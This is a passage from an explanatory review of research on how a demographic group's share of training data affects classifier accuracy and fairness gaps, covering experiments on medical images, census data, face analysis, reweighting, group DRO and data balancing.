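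Vethman and colleagues drew these plots for age, using two kinds of model. XGBoost adds together many small decision trees, while logistic regression adds up risk factors, each with its own weight. For diabetes, data from either age group generally helped both groups. For cardiovascular disease, XGBoost learned about each group mainly from that group's own data. With logistic regression, adding younger participants lowered the AUC for older people, and the researchers strongly advise training a separate model for them. A likely reason is the one in Keeling's stroke example, since logistic regression normally gives each risk factor the same weight at every age. How much a group needs its own data can therefore depend on the model as well as on the people.

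### Removing members of a disadvantaged group

Ceccon and colleagues removed 20, 80 or 100 percent of a disadvantaged group from the training data in five tabular datasets and two medical image collections. The table gives the gap in true positive rates in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows how much the gap varied between runs.

| Dataset and attribute | What the model predicts | None removed | 20% removed | 80% removed | All removed | Standard deviation |
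|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | High income | 8 | 9 | 9 | 21 | 2 to 7 |
| Adult, marital status | High income | 36 | 36 | 37 | 29 | 3 to 4 |
| Compas, race | No reoffending | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 2 to 3 |
| Crime, race | Low violent crime | 33 | 36 | 30 | 28 | 11 to 14 |
| Folktables, race | Employment | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| German, age | Good credit risk | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 to 13 |
| NIH, sex | Chest disease | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 to 2 |
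| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | Skin condition | 9 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 2 |

Removing even 80 percent of the group from the training data hardly changed the gaps. Removing the whole group significantly widened two of the eight gaps, for women in the income data and women in the chest X-rays. It significantly narrowed one, between married and unmarried people.

Unmarried people were about half of the income dataset and few of them had high incomes, so leaving them out raised the proportion of high earners in the training set from roughly 25 to 45 percent. A model trained on a higher proportion of high earners will usually predict high incomes more often, which can raise the true positive rate for unmarried people and narrow the gap. The narrowing therefore probably doesn't mean that unmarried people benefit from being left out. The experiment changed the base rate and the size of the training set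 along with the group's share, so it can't isolate the effect of share.

It also measured gaps between groups, which can stay the same while both groups do worse. In the chest X-rays, true positive rates fell slightly for both women and men as the researchers removed women from the training data.

In a further experiment, Ceccon and colleagues changed one in five of the group's positive labels to negative. They report that leaving the group out may then be better for its members than including it. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was less than its standard deviation. This is weak evidence for excluding a group with faulty labels.

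### What would a fair test look like?

A fair test changes a group's share and nothing else that affects accuracy. The experiments above differ in how close they come.

| Experiment | Training size fixed? | Base rate fixed? | Training mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larrazabal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Weng and colleagues | Yes | No, it differs by sex | 3 |
| Čevora and colleagues | Yes | Does not apply | 2 |
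| Vethman and colleagues, association plot | Yes | Yes | 0 to 100% in steps |
| Ceccon and colleagues | No | No | 4 |
| Raumanns and colleagues, sex | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Raumanns and colleagues, age | No | Yes | 3 |

Three of the experiments held the training set's size and base rate fixed while varying the proportions of men and women. Share mattered in the X-ray and skin lesion experiments but not in the Lifelines experiment, so poor control of size and base rate can't fully explain the disagreement. The type of data may also matter, since a network trained on images has to handle differences between men's and women's bodies that a table of measurements leaves out.

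The test set needs to be chosen as carefully as the training set. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) resamples its test images to represent each group equally while maintaining disease prevalence. This keeps differences in base rates from appearing as differences in model performance. Resampling can't remove every difference between the groups, such as how often patients have chest drains.

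To check how much their results could vary by chance, Alloula and colleagues included a control in which they divided patients into two groups at random and varied each group's share. On skin lesions, the slope was −0.010 for the random groups and 0.058 for sex, well beyond what the control produced. However, their networks had already trained on both sexes before the experiment began, including any group whose share was later set to 0 percent.

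If a classifier's performance for a group stays flat as the group's share changes, share may have no effect, or the experiment may have had too little statistical power (the probability of detecting an effect that exists). *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, estimates power by simulation. With 500 patients in each group, a test would detect a true gap of five percentage points only 9 percent of the time. This rises to 73 percent with 8,000 patients per group and 88 percent with 12,000. The median group in the system's own benchmark had 308 test patients.

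Some of Ceccon and colleagues' null results are much more informative than others. The German credit dataset has only 1,000 applicants, and the test set of 100 includes about 19 people aged 25 or under. About 11 of those are good credit risks, so a single changed prediction moves the group's true positive rate by nine points. Judging by the spread between runs, the experiment could have missed a change of about 10 points in the gap on the German dataset and 11 points on the crime dataset. On Compas, it would probably have detected a change of 3 points, so the null result there is better evidence that a group's share of the data had little effect.

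Raumanns and colleagues' test sets had 632 images of each sex. In any one of these sets, an AUC gap of up to about 0.05 between the sexes could be due to chance, according to a standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC. The researchers averaged over five random selections, which reduces this uncertainty, but they ran no significance tests because they considered the number of observations too small. They found equal performance at several training mixes, but there could still be modest gaps between the sexes.

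Small datasets have limited other studies too. *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions* (2025) varied the shares of Black and white participants, but reports that its small dataset limited the statistical power of its analyses. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), models for heart scans did slightly better on women, but the difference was not significant. The paper leaves open whether more data would remove or enlarge it.

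Even a very large study can have too few cases when a disease is rare. If every Lifelines participant had usable data, about 1,700 would have developed diabetes. The researchers equalised two groups and divided the data into three parts, so each group could have had at most about 285 cases in a test set. If one group made up 10 percent of a training set, that set would have included fewer than 60 cases from the group.

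Vethman and colleagues could not run the test for ethnicity. Non-Western migrants were nearly 15 percent of the Dutch population but only 1.3 percent of Lifelines participants. The design requires enough members of a group to fill an entire training set, so it can't measure how under-representation affects a group that is almost absent from the data.

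## Why does share matter for some groups and not for others?

A larger share of the training data helps a group when the model can learn something from that group's examples that it can't learn from other groups' examples. In Kolla and Savadamuthu's face recognition experiment, for instance, accuracy on African faces depended far more on their presence in the training data than accuracy on Indian faces did. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, under-representation need not worsen a medical model's performance if the relationship between measurements and diagnosis is similar in every group. It is hard to know in advance which groups are alike in this way.

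### Eleven mixes of the same data

Most experiments on share divide a dataset in one or two ways, such as by sex and age. In a December 2025 paper, Alloula and colleagues divided each of their real datasets in 5 to 11 ways, which let them study what distinguishes the groups that benefit from a larger share. The paper covers four tasks: telling odd digits from even ones, detecting pleural effusion in chest X-rays, recognising malignant skin lesions, and spotting toxic online comments.

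The researchers first trained a network on a random sample of each dataset. They then fine-tuned it (continued its training on new data) using 11 mixes of equal size, in which one group's share ran from 0 to 100 percent. Three starting networks and three samples of the data gave nine results for each mix. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and fitted a straight line to each group's results.

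The table gives some of the slopes in percentage points, averaged over the two groups in each pair. A slope of 10 means that accuracy on a group rises by about 10 points as its share goes from 0 to 100 percent.

| Data | Groups | All layers fine-tuned | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the photographs | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin lesions | Trunk, limbs | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Skin lesions | Men, women | 5.8 | 0.4 |
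| Comments | Sexual orientation mentioned, not mentioned | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Comments | Race mentioned, not mentioned | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal view, side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable scanner, fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Under 60, over 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chest X-rays | Men, women | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | White, non-white | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The effect of a group's share depends on more than the attribute that defines the group. The share of women mattered for skin lesions but hardly at all for pleural effusion. The effects were also much smaller when the researchers adjusted only the network's last layer, the step that turns its internal numbers into an answer.

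Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for these differences: that share matters most for groups that were scarce in the original training data, that the network initially classified badly, or that had an unbalanced mix of labels. None consistently predicted the slopes. For example, only 23 percent of the X-rays showed support devices, such as tubes, yet raising that share did not improve accuracy when the researchers adjusted only the last layer.

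Two of the explanations fit some of the data. Groups with lower initial accuracy gained more in the comments (a correlation of 0.93) and, less strongly, in the X-rays (0.52). In the comments, the gain also correlated with the balance of labels, with a magnitude of 0.95. About 26 percent of the comments mentioning sexual orientation or race were toxic, compared with 10 or 11 percent of the others. Raising the share of these comments therefore raised the base rate of toxicity in the training set, which could have changed accuracy by itself.

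### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the data matters when latent separation is high, meaning that a network represents the two groups' examples of the same label differently. If the network represents B's malignant lesions much like A's, and B's benign lesions much like A's, it can learn to classify B's lesions from photographs of A. If the two groups' representations are far apart, it may have to learn from photographs of B.

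The digits make a clear test because the researchers knew what the network needed to learn. They coloured half of the digits red and half green, then trained a small network to tell odd from even. The answer depends on a digit's shape, not its colour, and learning that 2 and 4 are even does not help a network classify 6s and 8s if it was not trained on any. Digits above and below five should therefore be further apart in the network's representation than red and green ones.

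The measured distance was 0.17 for high and low digits and about half that for colours, close to the distance between random groups. When the researchers changed the mix, accuracy on high or low digits fell sharply as their share approached zero, while accuracy on red or green digits barely changed. The three common explanations could not have predicted this difference, because all four groups had the same base rate, initial accuracy and original share.

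### A limit on how much accuracy can change

The paper also proves a limit on how much a change of mix can affect a group when only the last layer changes:

|ΔAcc_g| ≤ 2ε + |ΔAcc|

Here ΔAcc_g is the change in accuracy on group g, ΔAcc is the change in accuracy on the whole test set, and ε is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the groups' representations. For malignant lesions, this distance is the difference between the groups' shares in the region of the representation where they differ most. If that region contains 60 percent of A's malignant lesions and 58 percent of B's, the distance is 0.02. A distance of 0 means that the groups have identical distributions, and 1 means that they do not overlap. The limit ε must also hold for benign lesions.

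The proof relies on the last layer dividing the representation into regions, one for each answer. Among lesions with the same label, the fraction of B's lesions in the correct region can differ from the fraction for all patients by at most ε. This holds whether the classifier is fine-tuned on the old mix or the new one, so accuracy on B can change by at most 2ε more than overall accuracy does. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one point, accuracy on B can change by at most five points.

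A small ε rules out a large effect, but the effect can also be small when ε is large. If B's camera gave every photograph a blue tint, the network might place the two groups far apart because of the tint, even though the same boundary separated malignant from benign lesions in both. Accuracy on B would then stay flat as B's share changed, even with ε close to 1.

Measuring ε is also difficult. The network describes each X-ray with 1,024 numbers, and the researchers compared the groups on one number at a time, then averaged the distances. Two groups can match on every number separately and still differ in how the numbers combine, so this average can be far below the distance that the theorem requires. Small samples, however, inflate the estimates. On the 1,000 skin-lesion test images, even random groups appeared to be more than 0.25 apart. The calculated limits are therefore useful for ranking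 groups but do not guarantee anything about a particular group.

### How well does separation predict sensitivity?

Groups with greater separation generally responded more to a change in share. This correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned whole networks or trained new ones from scratch. Training from scratch is valuable because the networks have no earlier training on a group whose share is later zero. In those networks, the loss (a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers) changed about ten times as steeply with share as in last-layer fine-tuning.

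The lower correlations are weak support, and each is based on only a few attributes (ten for the X-rays, six for the comments and five for the skin lesions). One result fits badly, because lesions on the trunk and limbs were about as close together as random groups, yet their slope was 8.2 points with full fine-tuning, the second steepest in the skin data. The theorem doesn't apply to full fine-tuning, which changes the whole network, and noise may have hidden a real separation. Still, a hospital that relied on the measured distance would have wrongly expected the share of each body site not to matter.

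To test whether separation causes sensitivity, Alloula and colleagues trained X-ray networks with a penalty for placing the groups far apart. This reduced the measured separation by 13 percent, and the average accuracy slope fell from 0.010 to zero, as the hypothesis predicts. However, overall accuracy also fell from 79.4 to 73.7 percent, a much larger loss than the one point that had depended on share. The penalty may therefore have removed information about the disease as well as the groups.

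The hypothesis would be most useful to developers who adapt foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use. Alloula and colleagues tested two radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. In both, X-rays taken from different views or with different procedures were furthest apart, followed by groups based on age, ethnicity and sex. Balancing the fine-tuning data by view or procedure raised the groups' average accuracy by two or three points, while balancing it by sex or race had little effect. Correlations between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. A hospital with a limited budget could measure these distances before deciding which images to buy.

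These results come from dividing patients into two groups, which can hide differences within each group. Even if the share of non-white patients makes no difference, the share of one ethnic group within that category might. Alloula and colleagues warn that someone could misuse such findings to avoid collecting data on marginalised groups. Their method also doesn't identify the best share.

### Harder tasks and noisier labels

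Groups may also differ in how hard they are to classify. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, tested this with artificial data in which each point represented a healthy or diseased man or woman. They made the task harder for women by reversing some of the women's labels before training. With no reversed labels, equal shares worked best. As they reversed more labels, the best mix contained more women. This mix minimised the performance gap between men and women and maximised overall accuracy.

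Claucich and colleagues then looked for the best mix in real images. For lung opacity in chest X-rays, it was 60 percent women, though the accuracy gap was already small at equal shares. For recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, it was 80 percent men, which narrowed the accuracy gap by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.45 points compared with equal shares. In both cases, the "harder" group was the one with lower accuracy at equal shares, so calling it harder does not explain the gap. They acknowledge that a gap could also appear because one group's training examples were less varied.

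Noisy labels are a more specific explanation. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, analysed classifiers that use a threshold on a single measurement. In their model, the expected difference in error between groups 0 and 1 is

√(2/π) × (σ_0/√n_0 − σ_1/√n_1),

where σ is the amount of noise in a group's labels and n is its number of examples. The difference is zero when n_0/n_1 = σ_0²/σ_1². If group B's labels were twice as noisy as group A's, B would need four times as many photographs, or 800 out of 1,000. If they were ten times as noisy, B would need 99 percent of the photographs.

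Each term in the formula is the average error in estimating a threshold from n noisy observations. The formula therefore covers mistakes that more data can correct. It does not cover the error floor, or labels that are all wrong in the same direction, since such labeling errors do not cancel out over many examples as random ones do.

A model can also be too simple for the task. Borza and colleagues trained classifiers on census data with 21 mixes of women and men and found that the mix had little effect on predictions of high income, except when the data was all or nearly all one sex. Using more and deeper decision trees narrowed the gap in true positive rates between women and men, whatever the mix. Accuracy usually improved too, although AUC fell somewhat for the most complex models. The data contained enough information to serve the groups more equally, but the simpler models could not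 use it.

### A preference for simple patterns

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, which can leave one group worse off even when each group supplies half the data. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2023) measures this effect by training networks on each group separately and then on both together. If the performance gap between the groups is larger after joint training, the network has amplified the difference in how hard the groups are to learn.

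The first experiment combined an easy task, telling flowers from aquatic mammals, with harder ones, such as telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores, and treated the tasks as two groups. ResNet-18, a widely used network, widened the gaps between the groups by about 19 percent on average. LeNet, an older and simpler network, narrowed them by 16 percent. LeNet was also less accurate overall, so the gaps may have narrowed only because it learned less about both groups.

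The researchers found a similar effect in FairFace, a collection of photographs labelled by race, sex and age. They used the same number of photographs and the same distribution of ages for each racial group, then trained ResNet-18 to estimate age. The model was least accurate on faces labelled Black. For all but one of the other groups, the accuracy gap was larger after joint training than after separate training. For faces labelled white, joint training made the gaps smaller than expected.

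Adding photographs of Black people until that group was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others narrowed the gaps. Showing the existing photographs of Black people twice as often also helped, but less. A larger share can therefore reduce a gap that under-representation did not cause. An auditor who saw only the improvement might wrongly conclude that the original training set had too few Black faces relative to the other groups.

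### Dividing the blame between algorithm and data

*Who's responsible?* (Yona, Ghorbani and Zou, 2021) proposes a way to attribute an accuracy gap between groups partly to the algorithm and partly to the training data. The method extends the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. The researchers trained a gender classifier on 1,000 photographs, of which 21 percent showed women and 5 percent showed Black people. The classifier was 22.9 points more accurate on white men than on Black women. Using their method, they attributed 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and 0.8 to the data.

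The calculation never tested a balanced mix, so it is not strong evidence that the mix hardly mattered. It compares the algorithm with an imaginary one that has no gap. With that benchmark, the algorithm's part of the blame equals its average gap over random subsets of the training photographs, from tiny subsets to the full set. A random subset usually has about the same mix as the whole, so the result shows that the gap was similar with less of the same data, not what would happen with a larger share of Black women. The calculation also ignores the 200,000 celebrity photographs that had trained an earlier part of the system.

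Yona and colleagues measured only equality between groups, so a classifier that flipped a coin would count as perfectly fair. They note that they might have attributed less of the unfairness to the algorithm if their measure had combined equality with accuracy.

Changing the algorithm while keeping the data fixed is a more direct test. One simple change is to use an ensemble, which averages the answers of several trained networks. Claucich and colleagues found that ensembles of up to 20 networks improved accuracy on blond hair by 1.5 points for men, the worse-served group, and 0.7 for women. Ensembles do not always favour the worse-served group. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports that they benefit groups unevenly in face and medical images, and that differences in how much the networks disagree about each group can explain this.

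### Misleading clues and the limits of balancing

A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps predict labels in the training data but not elsewhere. If most of the hospital's malignant lesions came from group A, a network might treat signs that a patient belongs to A as evidence of malignancy. Adding more photographs of B, with the same proportions of benign and malignant lesions as before, would raise B's share but leave the misleading pattern in place.

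A common remedy is joint balancing, which gives every group the same base rate. It multiplies the weight of each example by P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y,Z), where Y is the label and Z is the group. Rare combinations, such as malignant lesions in B, gain weight. The groups' shares stay the same, so joint balancing can help a group without giving it more of the data.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that balancing the data can also fail. They built tasks with known misleading clues and tested networks on data in which those clues no longer predicted the label.

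| Task | Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with one misleading clue | Unbalanced | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits with one misleading clue | Jointly balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Digits with a second misleading clue | Jointly balanced | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits with a clue that depends on label and group | Jointly balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Helpfulness of product reviews | Balanced by label only | 55.8% | 9.2% |
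| Helpfulness of product reviews | Jointly balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |

In the first digit task, the clue was the colour of a strip of red or blue noise across the top of the image. The colour usually went with the correct label, and joint balancing removed that link. The second task added a green cross whose position was also linked to the label, and balancing by the strip's colour did not remove this second link. In the third task, the strip's colour depended on both the label and the group, so it still gave information about the label after balancing.

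Balancing failed on the reviews for another reason. A digit determines what its image looks like, but a review's text influences whether people find it helpful. Selecting reviews so that label and group are unrelated can create a new relationship between the group and the parts of the text that affect helpfulness. Joint balancing helped the worst-served group, but it reduced the information that the network could safely use. For such tasks, Schrouff and colleagues recommend penalizing differences between the groups' predictions without balancing the data first.

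Joint balancing provably gives the best possible result if the data meet two conditions and the trained network separates the genuine signs of a label from the rest of the input. First, among examples with the same label, the genuine signs of that label must look the same in both groups. Second, after balancing, the rest of the input must give no further information about the label. Balancing can occasionally succeed even when these conditions fail.

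Researchers rarely know all the misleading clues in a real dataset. Schrouff and colleagues looked for the cause of an accuracy gap between groups in CelebA, the celebrity photographs that Claucich and colleagues had used. About half of the women in CelebA have blond hair, compared with 7 percent of the men. Joint balancing raised the worst group's accuracy from 31.4 to 67.4 percent, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9 percent. Starting from a network trained on a bigger image collection raised the worst group's accuracy by about five points. Penalising predictions that depended on gender, this time with unbalanced data, lowered it to 14.6 percent.

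They interpret this drop as a sign of a second, unidentified clue. Claucich and colleagues attributed the gap they found in CelebA at equal shares to difficulty, but it may have the same source. Both teams balanced the photographs by gender and hair colour, which would not remove a clue that nobody labelled.

How a developer obtains more examples can also introduce new clues. Borza and colleagues built training sets of intensive-care patients by sampling from all patients or by choosing which hospitals to sample from. When they sampled from all patients, a larger share helped a group or made no clear difference. When they chose hospitals, raising a sex or ethnic group's share above its share of the test set made the classifier worse for everybody, probably because the extra patients came from an unusual selection of hospitals.

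### When do groups help each other?

If a classifier's performance on group B stays flat as photographs of B replace photographs of group A, the photographs of A may be as useful for B as B's own, so the gain from adding one offsets the loss from removing the other. B might still benefit from more photographs in total.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied an artificial problem in which a small group usually gained from sharing a classifier with a larger group if the two groups' labelling rules were similar. Whether the larger group also gained depended on the number of examples relative to the number of features (the measurements that describe each example).

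With very few examples, the shared classifier fitted chance patterns, and accuracy suffered most for the smaller group. With a moderate number, sharing helped both groups. With many examples, sharing no longer helped the larger group. That group had enough data to learn its own rule, and the smaller group's slightly different rule pulled the shared classifier away from it.

A group's share of the data can matter even when the same rules determine the correct label for every group. The shared classifier could still favour the larger group when labels were correlated with group membership, because that correlation is a misleading clue.

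Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also propose giving each group its own network, with a penalty that keeps the two networks similar. Their model predicts that a suitable penalty narrows the gap without reducing accuracy for the larger group. Preliminary tests on CelebA were promising, but the researchers caution that real data may contain more complicated relationships.

### Telling the causes apart

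A gap can have several causes, and a larger share can help with some but not others. The table lists what to expect when a group's share rises in a training set of fixed size. Its checks narrow down the possible causes, but only a controlled experiment can confirm how much share matters for a particular model.

| Cause of the gap | Effect of raising the group's share | How to check |
|---|---|---|
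| The model needs different features for the group | Accuracy on the group rises, often most steeply when its share is very small | Compare the groups' latent separation with that of random groups, then train on several mixes |
| Random errors in the group's training labels | Accuracy rises, but the group may need more than an equal share | Have experts relabel a sample, and test on the corrected labels |
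| Labels wrong in one direction | Little improvement, or more of the same error | Compare the labels with an independent measure of the outcome |
| Ambiguous cases or unreadable images | Little change once the model has learned the general pattern | See whether experts also fail, and whether new kinds of information help |
| A model too simple for both groups' patterns | The group may gain while the other loses | Train a more flexible model on the same data |
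| A preference for simple patterns | The gap may narrow only when the harder group has more than an equal share | Compare the gap after joint training with the gap after training on each group alone |
| A known misleading clue | Little change if the link between clue and label stays the same | Test on data without that link, then try joint balancing |
| An unidentified misleading clue | Unpredictable, because the new examples may strengthen or weaken it | See whether a gap survives joint balancing, and compare examples from different sources |

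## Does collecting more data close the gap?

More data can narrow a gap, leave it unchanged or widen it, depending on whose data developers add and what the labels record. The hospital with 900 photographs of group A and 100 of group B has three options. It could collect more in the same proportions, such as another 9,000 of A and 1,000 of B, which would raise B's count but not its share. It could photograph only patients in group B, which would raise both. Or it could collect nothing new and give B more influence on training, by reweighting (making each photograph of B count for more) or resampling (repeating photographs of B or discarding photographs of A).

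### More data in the same proportions

If errors follow the scaling law from learning theory, adding data in the same proportions narrows the gap only until it equals the difference between the groups' error floors. Zhioua and Binkytė (2023), in *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning*, trained classifiers on random samples of census and criminal-justice records, with each group in its natural proportion. They drew 30 samples of each size, starting at 10 people, and averaged the gaps. In small samples, the gaps in true and false positive rates differed considerably from those in the largest sample. As the samples grew, the gaps approached their large-sample values, which need not be zero.

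### The companies named in *Gender Shades*

The best-known case of companies reducing a gap followed the *Gender Shades* audit. All three audited companies released new versions of their products within seven months of the audit. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) report testing the products again in August 2018, using the same portraits of members of parliament. The companies are unlikely to have trained on this benchmark, because the researchers had not shared it with them. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product mislabelled.

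| Product | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 9.9 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women. It rose by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men, because the products had made almost no errors on them in 2017. Microsoft and Face++ nearly closed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, and IBM halved it.

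Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.4 percent of the darker-skinned women, and Kairos's 22.5 percent. This suggests that the first audit prompted the companies it covered to improve, although without 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, it isn't certain that those two had improved less.

*Representation Matters* cites the episode as evidence that targeted collection can work, and says the companies selectively gathered more data. But IBM had changed more than its data. Its new version used "different training data and different recognition capabilities", according to a company statement quoted by Quartz. Microsoft said only that it had taken steps to improve accuracy, and Megvii, the maker of Face++, did not reply to the researchers. To isolate the effect of the data, a company would have had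 to train its old model on the new photographs. None published such a test, so the improvement can't be credited to data alone.

Looser thresholds for labelling a face female can't explain the whole improvement, because errors on men also fell for all three products.

In IBM's own test, the new version's error rate on darker-skinned women was about 3.5 percent, roughly a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini later measured. IBM used a similar but not identical set of faces. The difference between the two results is a reason to be cautious about companies' own reports of how far they have closed a gap.

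### When more data widen the gap

Zhioua and Binkytė found that collecting more data on an under-represented group often widened the measured gap between groups, which they call discrimination. They trained classifiers on Dutch census records of 100 men and between 2 and 100 women. They chose the women at random, as in ordinary data collection, and averaged the results over 50 samples of each size. The gaps between the sexes in true positive rate, false positive rate, overall error and the rate of positive predictions grew as the number of women rose. Only the gap in AUC did not grow. The researchers report a similar pattern with other datasets and learning methods, and when they kept 100 women and added men.

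A likely explanation is that the model learns from the extra data to score men and women differently. Suppose 60 percent of men and 30 percent of women have well-paid jobs, and a model has to predict who does. With only two women in the training data, the model learns almost nothing about women, so it scores them by age and education, as it does men. It then correctly identifies well-paid women about as often as well-paid men. With 100 women, it can learn that women are less often well paid than men with the same education. It gives women lower scores and misses more of those who are well paid, so the gap in true positive rates widens. Its accuracy for women may still rise, because most women are not well paid.

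This would also explain why AUC behaves differently. A group's AUC depends on how the model ranks the group's members against one another, and subtracting the same amount from every woman's score doesn't change that ranking. The gap in overall error is harder to interpret because it can also widen when a model improves for the group that already had fewer errors.

Two further results fit this explanation. A person's sex influenced the predictions more as the numbers of men and women became more equal. When the researchers added only women with positive outcomes, the gaps shrank. Sex again became more influential, but this time the model was learning to associate being a woman with a positive outcome. This training set overstates how often women have that outcome, so the smaller gaps may come with more false positives.

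The experiment used at most 200 people per training set, and Zhioua and Binkytė warn that chance variation can make conclusions about discrimination unreliable when training sets are very small or very uneven. Ceccon and colleagues removed up to 80 percent of a disadvantaged group from larger datasets and saw little change in the gaps. The gap may therefore widen mainly while a model is first learning about a group.

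The result also doesn't contradict the re-audit of face analysis. Zhioua and Binkytė cite research suggesting that extra data on a minority help especially when the model predicts the same attribute that defines the group. The programs in *Gender Shades* labelled people's sex, so more photographs of women could help them recognise women. In the census task, sex was an input used to predict something else.

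### Choosing whose data to add

Developers can add data in batches and measure the gaps between groups after each one, which reduces the risk of collecting the wrong data. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) tests such a method on models that predict people's movements. Before each batch, the method uses the groups' counts and current accuracy to decide whom to collect data from. This reduced the disparity between groups by 30 to 50 percent early on. By the fourth batch, overall accuracy was about the same as with the other selection methods. The test covered a single county and used estimated group labels because people's actual demographics were unknown.

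The group with the least data is not always the one the classifier works worst for, as Hong and colleagues found in face recognition, so it matters to measure each group's accuracy. The source of the new examples matters too. When Borza and colleagues increased a group's share by choosing which hospitals to sample from, the classifier sometimes became worse for everybody. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a case study of intensive care, likewise describes a gap between general advice to improve the data and what works in practice.

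### Reweighting existing data

Importance weighting multiplies each example's contribution to the training error by γ_g/α_g, the group's prevalence divided by its share of the data. At the hospital, group B is 30 percent of the patients and 10 percent of the photographs, so each photograph of B gets a weight of 0.3/0.1, or 3. Each photograph of A gets 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The 100 photographs of B then carry 30 percent of the total weight, the same as B's share of the patients.

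The weights correct the proportions but add no information about B. They triple the influence of each photograph of B, including any that are mislabelled, so results vary more from one training set to the next. If errors are equally variable within each group, the 1,000 weighted photographs estimate a model's error on the hospital's patients only about as precisely as 692 photographs collected in the right proportions.

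*Representation Matters* proves a more general version of this point. For a given model, the best weights depend on how much the loss varies within each group. If a developer's weights are far from these, a different mix of the same number of examples, weighted differently, would give the same estimate on average with less variance. When the loss varies equally within each group, the best weights are equal, so the hospital would do better to collect examples in the right proportions than to reweight them afterwards.

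Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, has a different goal. It ignores prevalence and minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest. In practice, the training program keeps adjusting the weights, giving more to the groups with the highest current loss. Suppose the hospital could choose between three models:

| Model | Error on A | Error on B | Average at the training shares (90/10) | Average at the patients' shares (70/30) | Higher of the two errors |
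|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 20% | 6.5% | 9.5% | 20% |
| Second | 8% | 12% | 8.4% | 9.2% | 12% |
| Third | 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10% |

Ordinary training favours the first model, importance weighting favours the second, and group DRO favours the third. Group DRO gives the lowest error on B, but it doubles the error on A compared with ordinary training. If many photographs of B were unreadable, group DRO could greatly increase the error on A while barely reducing the error on B.

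Both methods can also stop working in large neural networks, which can often fit every training example perfectly. Once every group's training error is zero, changing the weights doesn't change which model is best. Reweighting therefore usually needs early stopping or regularisation, which penalises overly complex solutions. Discarding data can have an effect without either, because it changes which examples the network has to fit.

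### Balancing by discarding data

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares these methods on four common test problems, each with a misleading clue. A group here is a combination of a label and an attribute, such as the rare blond men in CelebA's hair-colour task. In Waterbirds, the classifier has to tell land birds from water birds, and the background is the misleading clue. In MultiNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and in CivilComments, whether an online comment is toxic. The table gives the accuracy on the worst-served group, in percent.

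| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting to balance labels | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Discarding data to balance labels | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Reweighting to balance groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding data to balance groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
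| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Simple group balancing did about as well as group DRO on every problem except MultiNLI. The smallest group in CelebA has 1,387 photographs, so cutting all four groups to that size leaves 5,548 of the original 162,770, or 3.4 percent. A network trained on this subset was about six points more accurate on the worst-served group than one trained on all the photographs. Idrissi and colleagues therefore question the advice to "just collect more data" when the aim is to help that group.

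They suggest that group DRO performed best on MultiNLI because the dataset's misleading clue, words such as "no" and "never", appears in only a small part of the data. Balancing the groups discards most of the useful examples to remove a minor problem, whereas group DRO can make a smaller correction.

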